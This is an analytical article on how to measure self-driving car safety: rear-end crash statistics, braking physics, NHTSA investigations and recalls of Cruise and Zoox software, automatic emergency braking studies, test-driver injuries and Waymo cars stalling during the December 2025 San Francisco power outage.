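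Goodall's conclusion also combines two companies with opposite patterns. Waymo's car was stopped in 79% of its struck-from-behind crashes, compared with 30% for Cruise. Applying those shares to each company's rate gives Waymo about 8 such crashes per million miles while stopped and 2 while moving, and Cruise about 13 while stopped and 31 while moving. Waymo's moving cars therefore had a lower rate than the volunteers in business areas, so its whole excess came from stopped cars, while Cruise's came mostly from moving ones. This makes sudden braking a more plausible explanation for Cruise than it seems from the combined figures, and Cruise later recalled its software because of unexpected hard braking.

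These results are compatible with the near-parity on Waymo's hub. Goodall counted every contact, and most were slow and did minimal damage, whereas the hub's figures cover injuries. A self-driving car could be bumped lightly much more often than a human-driven car and still be no more likely to be in a rear-end crash that hurts someone. The fleets and their software also changed.

### When a high share accompanies a low rate

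In February 2026 Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee about Waymo's safety claims. According to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026), the group found that about 80% of the crashes Waymo reports are rear-end impacts, compared with a national average of about 30% for human drivers.

That share also depends on how often every other kind of crash happens, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean Waymo has a problem with rear-end crashes. On the hub, Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes fell from 0.62 to 0.32 per million miles, while all others fell from 3.15 to 0.35. The front-to-rear share of the total therefore almost tripled, even though the rate of those crashes nearly halved.

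To turn shares into a comparison of rates, one also needs the overall crash rates. If *s* is the share of crashes that are rear-end and *R* is the overall crash rate, then

$$\frac{\text{Waymo's rear-end rate}}{\text{human rear-end rate}} = \frac{s_W}{s_H} \times \frac{R_W}{R_H}$$

With rear-end shares of 80% for Waymo and 30% for human drivers, Waymo's rear-end crash rate is higher than the human rate only if its overall crash rate is more than 37.5% (30/80) of the human one. IIHS put Waymo's overall rate at 32% of the human rate, which would make its rear-end rate about 15% lower than the human one.

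Even this calculation mixes different kinds of crashes. The 80% comes from Waymo's reports to the government, which include very light contacts, while IIHS's figure covers only reportable crashes. The letter's figures are a good reason to examine rear-end crashes, but they cannot show that Waymo has more of them per mile.

Shares are still useful where companies keep their mileage private. Jang compared the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA with the mix among human crashes, and found two differences that held up under several definitions of a reportable crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of the companies' crashes, between 23% and 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was between 19% and 56%. Neither result proves that these companies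 crash less often, but for Waymo both are consistent with the rates on the hub, where intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell by more than the total.

Jang also found that when every crash that ended with a tow was counted, backing crashes' share of the total looked 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no backing crashes remained. Each had been counted solely because the company had towed its own car.

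### What liability counts leave out

Another way to split the total is to count only the crashes for which the self-driving car's operator has to pay, as Swiss Re and Waymo did with insurance claims. Their first study, covering 3.8 million miles, found no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. In their later study of 25 million miles, property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, a reduction nearly as large as the one for injury claims.

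Third-party liability claims against Waymo give an independent view of the harm it causes, because they come from people outside the company seeking compensation. However, when another driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, that driver's insurer normally pays, and the crash adds nothing to the robotaxi's liability record.

In the hub's figures, removing the estimated struck-from-behind crashes from both sides leaves Waymo with 103 injury crashes and human drivers with about 938, so the reduction rises from 82% to 89%. If a new version of the software braked so erratically that three times as many drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind, more people would be hurt, and the reduction in all injury crashes would drop to 67%. The reduction in a liability count could stay at 89%, so an insurer would have little reason to worry.

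A count of airbag deployments can mislead in the same way. Waymo reports an 82% reduction in crashes where an airbag deployed in any vehicle, but a 95% reduction when it counts only airbags in its own cars. Frontal airbags respond to an impact from the front, so in a rear-end crash they are much more likely to go off in the striking vehicle. A fleet that seldom hits anyone but often gets hit will look better when only its own airbags are counted. The any-vehicle figure is therefore the right one for judging whether Waymo's driving causes crashes behind its cars.

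Fault is also hard to judge from crash reports, because the companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from the descriptions alone, then checked its answers against a separate field that records where the vehicles made contact. According to that field, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified it as such in only 7 of them, even though it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only the contact. The recorded points of contact are therefore a better starting point for sorting crashes by role, and a company's account of who caused a crash deserves some suspicion.

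### Weighting crashes by harm

Delta-v helps to separate light contacts from crashes that hurt people. In the simplest case, two vehicles collide in a straight line and do not bounce apart. The change in the first vehicle's speed is

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,u$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the vehicles and *u* is the speed at which they come together. Two cars of equal mass that meet at 10 mph each change speed by 5 mph. If the other vehicle weighs twice as much, the car changes speed by nearly 7 mph.

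When two cars of equal mass collide, a delta-v below 1 mph means their closing speed was less than 2 mph. Overall, 41% of Waymo's collisions have a delta-v below 1 mph, based on the vehicle whose speed changed more, with a range from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. Waymo estimates these values from its cars' sensors and says no reliable human figure exists for comparison, so the 41% cannot show that Waymo's crashes are gentler than human drivers'. But a software update that prevented all of these contacts and nothing else would greatly reduce the collision count while preventing almost no injuries.

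Traffic engineers have faced this problem with red-light cameras. A driver who notices a camera is more likely to brake for a yellow light, which prevents some side-impact crashes but can surprise the driver behind. The Federal Highway Administration's 2005 evaluation of cameras at 132 American intersections estimated how many crashes there would have been without them:

| | Expected without cameras | With cameras | Difference |
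|---|---|---|---|
| Side-impact crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −25% |
| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +15% |
| Both | 4,063 | 4,059 | −0.1% |

The cameras appear useless if judged by total crashes and harmful if judged by rear-end crashes alone. But side-impact crashes usually injure people more severely, and when the evaluators weighted each crash by its cost to society, they found that the cameras had a net benefit of about $39,000 per intersection per year.

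The same method works for a change in a driving policy. Suppose an update that brakes earlier near intersections prevents 4 side-impact crashes but adds 20 rear-end ones. The fleet has 16 more crashes, but the update still reduces total harm if the average side-impact crash does more than five times as much harm as the average rear-end crash. Anyone weighting crashes this way should choose the ratio before seeing the results, since it is easy to find one that justifies a decision already made.

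Weighting does not change the conclusion for Waymo. Every row of the injury table shows a reduction, and a weighted total is an average of those reductions, so for the types listed the overall reduction must be between 48% and 97% whatever the weights. Splitting crashes by role could in principle change the conclusion, because on the least favourable estimate above, which keeps the correction for unreported crashes, other vehicles rear-end Waymo's cars slightly more often than they rear-end human-driven cars. But each of those crashes would need to count about 240 times as much as any other injury crash to cancel the reductions elsewhere.

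Weighting by severity increases Waymo's advantage. Waymo had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. If each such crash counts as much as 20 lesser injury crashes, the overall reduction rises from 82% to 89%.

Rear-end crashes still deserve more than token weight. Goodall cites an estimate that whiplash injuries cost the United States $2.7 billion in 2002, or $3.9 billion in 2020 dollars. Each of the 88 front-to-rear crashes listed on Waymo's hub involved a reported injury, whichever driver was to blame.

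## Testing whether unnecessary braking causes crashes from behind

Investigators have to examine individual crashes to find out whether a self-driving car's braking contributed to a crash from behind, because a count of such crashes does not show their causes. For each crash, they need to determine whether the driver behind had room to stop, which depends on the speeds of the two vehicles, the gap between them, how quickly the driver behind reacts and how hard each vehicle brakes.

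### How much room a follower needs

Suppose two cars travel at the same speed *v* and the front one brakes at a rate *B*. The follower continues at *v* for a reaction time *ρ* and then brakes at a rate *b*. If the front car brakes hard, the two are closest once both have stopped. The gap needed to avoid a crash is the follower's stopping distance minus the front car's, as in the Mobileye engineers' rule for a follower that does not speed up before braking:

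$$G = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 35.06 metres to stop. A front car braking at 8 m/s² needs 11.22 metres, so the following driver has to be at least 23.8 metres back to avoid a collision.

If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s², the same formula gives 5.1 metres, which is too little. The follower now brakes harder than the car in front, so the two come closest while both are still moving, at the moment their speeds match. During the reaction time the front car loses 4.5 m/s and the gap shrinks by 3.4 metres. The follower then needs another 1.5 seconds to lose the extra speed, and the gap shrinks by a further 3.4 metres. Adding the two stages gives

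$$G = \frac{B\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(B\rho)^2}{2(b-B)} = \frac{bB\rho^2}{2(b-B)}$$

which comes to about 6.8 metres. This second formula applies when the speeds match before the front car stops, which in this example means a front car braking at less than about 3.6 m/s². Jin (2025), in *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety*, makes the same point about the computer models that inform how automated cars follow others: the gap has to be safe throughout the stop and not only at the end of it.

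Now put the follower 12 metres back, or 0.9 seconds behind. If the front car brakes gently, the gap never falls below about 5 metres. If it brakes hard, the follower has 23.2 metres before reaching the stopped car and uses up 20.1 of them before touching the brake. The speed at impact is

$$u = \sqrt{v^2 - 2b\left(G + \frac{v^2}{2B} - v\rho\right)} \approx 11.9 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 27 mph, hardly slower than the speed at which the follower started. With two cars of equal mass, each would have a delta-v of about 13 mph.

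This follower crashes if the front car brakes harder than about 3.9 m/s². Faster reactions help, but a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds still hits the hard-braking car at about 10 mph. A longer gap prevents the crash, since a driver two seconds (26.8 metres) behind stops with 3 metres to spare.

How hard the front car brakes matters less at very low speeds. At 7 mph, the same follower needs a gap of 3.9 metres if the car in front brakes at 3 m/s² and 4.9 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². Most of the risk at these speeds comes from stopping at all, which fits Goodall's finding that early test cars had their largest excess of rear impacts while stopped.

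The braking rates in the example are realistic, although researchers disagree about what counts as hard braking. *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020) lists values from earlier work. Some researchers treat 2 m/s² as comfortable and 2.94 m/s² as emergency braking, but American highway engineers consider 3.4 m/s² comfortable. One researcher assumed that any vehicle could brake at 8 m/s².

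Sharma and colleagues also had 48 people follow a simulated car at 30 mph through a series of stop signs. In one version the lead car braked at a constant rate, as they supposed an automated car would, and in the other it copied the braking of experienced human drivers. The participants' braking differed significantly from the "automated" car's but not from the human-like car's, which shows that people do not simply mirror the car in front. The experiment cannot show how they would cope with a sudden stop, because the lead car never braked harder than 3.25 m/s² in the automated version and every stop was at a sign they could see coming.

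A following driver can react sooner when the reason for a stop is visible. Jin argues that human drivers continually consider whether the car ahead might brake suddenly, and plan for it. A driver who sees a child run into the road can begin braking before the car in front does. If the car in front brakes for something that isn't there, the follower's first warning is its brake lights.

### The Cruise investigation

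In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise after three similar crashes. In each, another road user came up quickly behind a Cruise car, the car braked hard in response, and the two collided. A human safety driver was in the driver's seat each time.

NHTSA closed the case in August 2024 with a short summary, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024). Its investigators had analysed 7,632 times that Cruise's software braked hard. They selected these events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA decided that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these caused injuries, and all four involved a vulnerable road user, a term that covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

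Some of the 7,632 braking events were presumably justified and may have prevented collisions, but the summary does not give the number of justified events or prevented collisions. The figures therefore do not show that one needless stop in 763 leads to a crash. Suppose all 10 crashes followed needless braking. If 1,000 of the events were needless, one in 100 led to a crash, but if 7,000 were needless, it was one in 700. NHTSA also published no mileage with these figures, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate per mile.

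Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its American cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes the defect as unexpected braking, in rare circumstances, when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approaches from behind, and gives three errors that could produce it:

- The software wrongly predicted where a road user close behind was about to go. A cyclist about to pass the car, for instance, might seem to be on course to hit it.
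- The sensors became less precise when someone was very close to the car.
- The software responded to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the person behind.

The first two errors are especially harmful because braking is usually the wrong response to someone approaching from behind. Braking increases the closing speed and gives the other person less time to steer around the car. The third error is an ordinary false alarm, which becomes dangerous when someone is following closely.

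Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary. It had told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers do, and that updates had reduced the problem further. It identified eight collisions, not 10, that might be related. Cruise wrote that it was filing the recall to resolve the investigation, and it had already updated the software by then.

Both positions could be correct. A car could brake hard less often than human drivers overall and still have a fault that makes it brake at the wrong moment when a cyclist approaches. Rates of unexpected braking are also a poor way to compare risk unless the braking happens in similar situations. When people brake hard, it is often for something ahead that the driver behind may also see. Cruise's recall report does not include the figures behind its comparison, so outsiders cannot check how similar the situations were.

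NHTSA had also looked into Cruise cars that became stuck in the road, and found that none of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. A report in Insurance Journal applied this finding to the incidents in general, although it also mentions the 10 crashes.

### The Zoox investigation

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, had two similar crashes within five days in April 2024. In Las Vegas, one of its test cars was making a slow right turn when it braked for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who was apparently accelerating to overtake hit the back of the car. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up fast behind another test car and crossed from its left side to its right. The car braked, and the motorcycle hit its rear corner. Both cars had safety drivers.

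NHTSA opened an investigation in May and sent Zoox *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), which asked for every occasion when the software had braked at more than 0.4 g (3.924 m/s²). In the worked example, a follower needs 12.2 metres if the front car brakes at 0.4 g, so the threshold happens to be close to the braking rate at which a driver 12 metres back runs out of room.

NHTSA asked separately about collisions in which the car had braked for a road user whose front end was not ahead of the car's front end. It wrote that people behind the car could not reasonably anticipate or react to such braking. This criterion is a better filter than deceleration alone because it depends on what the car was braking for. It still does not show whether the braking was a mistake, since an overtaking motorcyclist may be about to cut in.

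In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. One did not meet the reporting criteria of the Standing General Order, so anyone relying on the public crash reports would have missed it.

Shepardson and Sophia report for Reuters that Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles in March 2025, citing two errors. When a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk, the software, in Zoox's words, "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". The software could also wrongly predict a collision and brake when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached quickly from behind. This second error closely resembles Cruise's.

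Like Cruise, Zoox had already changed its software and did not think a recall was needed. It told NHTSA that neither error was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were unlikely and the resulting crashes minor. The San Francisco crash was minor. The rider appeared to have scraped hands and declined medical attention, and the car had no damage. Nobody called the police, so a benchmark based on police records would leave the crash out. But a rider who falls in moving traffic can easily be hurt much worse than this one was, and three injuries in four collisions is a high share.

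Both companies persuaded NHTSA to close its investigation partly by showing that hard braking had become less common after the updates. This is a sensible check because hard braking is far more common than crashes. A fleet that averages two crashes from behind in a given period has a 14% chance of having none, even if nothing has changed. Chance has much less effect on a count of hundreds of braking events. However, software that brakes less for real hazards also produces fewer hard-braking events, so the check only works alongside a count of collisions with whatever was ahead of the car.

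### Working out what caused a crash

Neither a deceleration threshold nor a report that somebody hit the car from behind establishes that its braking was at fault. Four questions help to decide, preferably in this order:

1. Was there a real hazard? It has to be something that a careful driver would have braked for with what was visible at the time, even if it came to nothing.
2. Would gentler braking have avoided it? A car can be right to slow down and wrong to brake as hard as it does.
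3. Would an attentive driver have stopped, following at the distance that the actual driver kept? If so, distraction was probably part of the cause.
4. What would have happened without the braking? The answer may be nothing at all, or a worse crash with someone else.

To see how the answers interact, return to the two cars 12 metres apart at 30 mph, and suppose that a person steps into the road ahead. The front car takes half a second to respond:

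| Distance to the person | Front car brakes at | Outcome for the person | Outcome for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 3.5 m/s² | Car stops 2.6 m short | Stops in time |
| 35 m | 8 m/s² | Car stops 17 m short | Hits the front car at 27 mph |
| 20 m | 3.5 m/s² | Car hits the person at 21 mph | Stops in time |
| 20 m | 8 m/s² | Car stops 2 m short | Hits the front car at 27 mph |

In the second and fourth rows, the front car brakes identically and the follower has the same crash. At 35 metres, the hazard is real, but the braking is much harder than necessary, and a gentler stop would have protected everyone. At 20 metres, only hard braking avoids hitting the person, so it is the right choice even though the crash behind would push the front car forward by about two metres. If nobody had stepped out, the braking would have caused a crash without preventing one. All three cases would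 look the same in a count of rear impacts.

Zoox has described a crash in San Francisco in which its car clearly needed to brake. A cyclist on an electric bike veered left in front of the car, which was going through an intersection on a green light. The car braked hard, "appropriately" in Zoox's account, but the two still collided. If a driver behind had also hit the car, it would have been wrong to blame that second crash on over-caution.

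Answering these questions takes more evidence than a crash report contains. NHTSA asked Zoox for a timeline of each incident starting 30 seconds beforehand, with video, the car's speed when it began to brake and its peak deceleration. It also asked for the paths the software had predicted for other road users and the confidence level it assigned to each prediction. The predicted paths are particularly useful because they show what the car was braking for. NHTSA also asked how the braking in these incidents avoided collisions or made them less severe, which is close to the fourth question.

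Without such records, the cause is easy to miss. Zoox's report to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash, republished on the website Platform Aeronaut, describes the motorcyclist's movements in detail but states only that the car "braked" before the safety driver took over. A reader would reasonably blame the motorcyclist. Zoox revealed in the recall, 11 months after the crash, that its software had wrongly anticipated a collision.

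### Fault and cause

One objection is that drivers have a duty to leave enough room to stop, so whatever the car in front does, a driver who hits it was following too closely or not paying attention. Research largely supports this. *A Simulation-Based Study of the Effect of Brake Light Flashing Frequency on Driver Brake Behavior* reviews studies that attribute most rear-end crashes to the following driver's mistakes, such as distraction or too short a gap. The worked example supports it too, since a driver two seconds behind would have stopped in time even after the hardest braking.

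There is also a good practical reason to hold followers to this duty. A car should not brake less for a pedestrian just because someone is tailgating it. If a self-driving car never braked harder than 3.9 m/s², to protect a driver 12 metres behind, it would hit a person who stepped out 20 metres ahead.

But legal fault is different from causal contribution. Courts and insurers decide fault by asking who failed in a duty. Something contributed to a crash if the crash would not have happened without it, and several things can meet that test. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason and the driver 12 metres behind hits it, either a longer gap or gentler braking would have prevented the crash. The front car's mistake was therefore as necessary to the crash as the short gap, even though the following driver may have to pay for all the damage.

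NHTSA kept this distinction when it concluded that Cruise and Zoox vehicles "contributed to" the collisions, which leaves open whether the drivers behind had also made a mistake. The research on distraction and short gaps also includes evidence that the front car's speed and rate of deceleration affect how quickly the driver behind responds.

When judging a driving policy, it is more useful to ask whether its braking causes crashes than who is to blame for them. A company cannot make other people keep their distance, but it can correct its own software in every car it runs. Doing so would protect other road users, including motorcyclists and cyclists, who are highly vulnerable in a crash even when they are to blame. It would also protect passengers, because hard braking can injure them even without a collision.

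A sensible rule is to attribute a crash to the braking if it would not have happened with the gentlest braking the situation allowed. If there was no hazard, that means no braking at all. The follower's distance and attention should be recorded as a second cause, without ruling out the first.

### Crashes that no braking policy would prevent

Some cars are hit from behind without having done anything unusual. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found examples when they simulated how the company's software would have driven in real fatal crashes (*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, 2021). They started with every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and reconstructed the 72 that suited the study and had enough information. They then replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software, one at a time.

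In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and it avoided all of the crashes. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82%) and made four less severe (10%). The remaining three (8%) were unchanged, and in all three another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo.

The Waymo was not braking in any of the three crashes. It was waiting at a red light in one, starting off after the light turned green in another, and driving at a constant speed in the third. In each, it behaved much as the original human driver had and could have done little or nothing to prevent the crash. This is good evidence that some rear impacts will happen however well a car drives, and a fair assessment should not count these against the car.

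The study cannot show how often self-driving cars cause rear impacts by braking. Humans drove every vehicle in the crashes it began with, so none of those crashes could have been caused by an error peculiar to self-driving software. The researchers acknowledge that new kinds of crash might arise, for instance if people misread what a self-driving car is about to do. They also always classed the vehicle behind as the initiator of a front-to-rear crash, so a car that stopped abruptly for no reason would still count as the responder.

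In 12 of the 32 successes (37.5%), the software avoided the crash by braking harder than 0.5 g or swerving. Another limitation is that the reconstructions mostly left out traffic that was not part of the original crash. If somebody had been 12 metres behind in one of those 12 cases, the simulation would probably not have shown whether they could stop. The software's choice was right, because almost any driver would risk a rear impact to avoid a fatal crash, but the results omit most of the rear impacts it might have caused.

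### Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars

Many cars with human drivers already have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision with the vehicle ahead and the driver does not brake. Its effects are easier to measure than those of a small robotaxi fleet because millions of otherwise similar cars have been on the road with and without it.

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crash rates in 22 American states. Cicchino works for IIHS. Most of the comparisons were between cars of the same model whose buyers had or had not chosen the optional system. The low-speed system came as standard on two Volvo models, which Cicchino compared with similar luxury cars:

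| System | Hits the vehicle ahead | Struck from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −13% |
| Automatic braking up to 19 mph, with no warning | −43% | −12% |
| Warning and automatic braking at higher speeds | −50% | +20% |

The most capable system halved the number of times cars ran into the vehicle ahead, and cut such crashes with injuries by 56%. But drivers behind hit these cars 20% more often. If a group of cars without the system had 100 crashes of each kind, the same cars with it would hit the vehicle ahead 50 times and be hit from behind 120 times. The total would fall from 200 to 170, so the system is still clearly worth having, but the extra rear impacts would offset two-fifths of the crashes it prevents.

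The 20% increase may have several explanations. The cars may brake more abruptly than their drivers would have, leaving less room for the vehicle behind. This fits the result for warnings alone, which may prompt drivers to brake earlier and more smoothly. Part of the increase could also come from how researchers classify pile-ups. In a later study, Cicchino counted any vehicle with a first impact to its front as a striking vehicle. If the 2017 study did the same, a car that hit the one ahead before being hit from behind would have counted as striking. With automatic braking, that car might stop in time, still be hit from behind, and count as struck, even though the car behind would have hit it either way. People who pay for optional safety equipment may also drive differently from those who don't.

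Later research has confirmed that automatic braking reduces crashes into the vehicle ahead, but most of it has not examined whether the braking also causes crashes from behind. Cicchino (2018), in *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, found 43% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and 64% fewer with injuries, but studied only crashes in which the equipped car hit another vehicle. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reports a 39% reduction and excludes cars hit from behind because the technology was not expected to prevent those crashes. That doesn't justify ignoring them, since the technology might cause more of them even if it prevents none.

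The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), from a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA run by the non-profit MITRE. It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for the 2015 to 2017 model years to 52% for 2021 to 2023 as the systems improved. The researchers knew which cars had the system but not whether it was switched on, so the effect of a working system may be larger.

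Some studies use a method that would hide an increase in rear impacts. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023), a study of pickup trucks, used the ratio of striking to struck vehicles in one of its two analyses, as Jang did for driverless cars. With Cicchino's figures, striking crashes fall by 50% and struck crashes rise by 20%, so the ratio falls by 58%. The system would then appear to prevent 58% of striking crashes instead of 50%. The pickup study's other analysis avoids this error by using crashes per registered vehicle.

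Ordinary cars can also brake unnecessarily. In March 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, listing 46 reports. Cicchino's 20% increase in rear impacts covers both needed and needless activations, so we can't use it to work out how many of those impacts a better system would avoid. Separating the two would require the kind of evidence NHTSA requested from Zoox, but for a large sample of ordinary cars.

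## Recording harms that produce no crash report

Sudden braking can injure a passenger even if nothing touches the car. A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place can delay an ambulance. Riders who tire of slow trips may go back to human drivers, who crash more often. None of these harms adds to the robotaxi's collision rate. Evidence of them is in workplace injury logs, emergency dispatch records and the companies' own trip data, much of which is private.

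### Injuries inside the car

In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published an investigation into injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers, using records that employers had submitted to OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025, most of them from hard braking, according to *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026).

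One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason. Another was off for 175 days after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. The injuries may have been equally bad, but only the first stop looks needless. Zoox drivers said their cars braked abruptly for road debris that did not exist and were still braking too hard in July 2026. Cars also stopped suddenly when an internal problem shut down the self-driving system, which the drivers call a "nogo" event.

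Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with its millions of test miles.

Testing that defence requires the test mileage for the same period. If Waymo's test drivers covered 20 million miles in 2025, their 11 injuries would equal 0.55 per million miles, not far below the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles of Waymo's driverless cars. At 50 million miles, the rate would be 0.22, a third of the crash figure. These rates are only roughly comparable, because test drivers try out unfinished software and the crash figure includes people outside the car. But they suggest that injuries from braking could add substantially to a fleet's injury count. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*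 notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the rise alone does not show that the braking got worse.

The number of injuries may be higher than 24. According to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2024), only workplaces with at least 100 employees in designated high-hazard industries have to submit details of each injury. There is no equivalent record for passengers. A company could create one by asking riders about pain after every hard stop and storing their answers with the car's deceleration and what it was braking for.

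### What braking does to the body

When a car brakes hard, the passenger's head and torso slow down at different rates. *Study of the Emergency Braking Test with an Autonomous Bus* describes the result as a lash-like movement that bends some neck vertebrae forwards while overextending others. The neck muscles matter most at low speeds. Drivers know when they are about to brake and can tense those muscles, but a robotaxi passenger looking at a phone cannot.

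*Surface Electromyography Study Using a Low-Cost System* put 18 volunteers through two automatic emergency stops, one with a warning and one without. The researchers kept the braking below the level that might injure anyone. Experiments with this limit can show how the neck responds, but not the deceleration at which injuries begin. That threshold probably varies a good deal with age, posture and seat belt use.

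Comfort limits are easier to find. Sharma and colleagues list values of 2 and 3.4 m/s² for comfortable braking. ISO 15622, an international standard for adaptive cruise control, limits automatic braking to an average of 3.5 m/s² at speeds above 45 mph and 5 m/s² below 11 mph. It also limits jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 2.5 m/s³ at the higher speeds and 5 m/s³ at the lower ones.

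Two stops with the same peak deceleration can feel different because their jerk differs. Suppose a car at 30 mph brakes at 3 m/s². If it reaches that deceleration in 0.2 seconds, the jerk is 15 m/s³ and the car stops in about 31 metres. If it takes 1.5 seconds, the jerk is 2 m/s³ and the car needs about 40 metres. Braking smoothly takes more distance, so the car has to detect the hazard earlier.

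Motion sickness comes from slower, repeated movements. ISO 2631-1, the international standard on human exposure to vibration, associates it with frequencies between 0.1 and 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every two to ten seconds. Much of the underlying research, however, concerns the vertical motion of ships. A hesitant car that creeps forward and slows every five seconds is within that range. If its acceleration varies smoothly between +1 and −1 m/s², its jerk peaks at about 1.3 m/s³. Such a car would meet the cruise control limits and never trigger a hard-braking threshold, but it might make its passengers sick.

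### The December 2025 power cut

A car that stays stopped affects everyone else who needs that stretch of road. The best-documented case began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars stood in the road waiting.

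In March 2026, Waymo told the city it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute, which is ample on a normal day. But if 1,500 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait nearly 11 minutes. Cars that then reached another junction where the traffic lights were out could rejoin the queue.

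The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 cars stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could have stopped several times, so the number of cars may have been lower. The stoppages add up to at least 53 hours, but the true total could be many times that. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

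At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Officials also showed video of fire trucks and city buses stuck behind Waymos. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders spent 53 minutes on hold. Roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars, and first responders moved two themselves.

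Waymo's cars were only one cause of the gridlock. Dark traffic signals slowed everybody, police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and the city asked residents to stay at home. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But a fleet can turn a modest delay into a much larger one. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system handles each car's request separately.

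Waymo has since changed its software so it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, and cars that reach a dark signal no longer need to request confirmation. It also says it can bring in more staff during major incidents, but it gave the city no numbers. At the hearing, Waymo would not commit to the fire department's request that it feed "avoid the area" alerts directly into its software. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

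The software change should reduce the queue, but it also removes a safety check. To judge it properly, evaluators would need to compare blocked roads and crashes at dark signals before and after the update.

### Other blocked streets

Waymo's cars caused another jam on 4 July 2026, when dozens became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). No injuries were reported. Flat batteries are not a sign of over-caution, and the cause was different enough that the incident provides little evidence about whether the December fix worked. Still, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for new rules on robotaxis at major events. A congressman then proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders, according to Pho's *Federal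 lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

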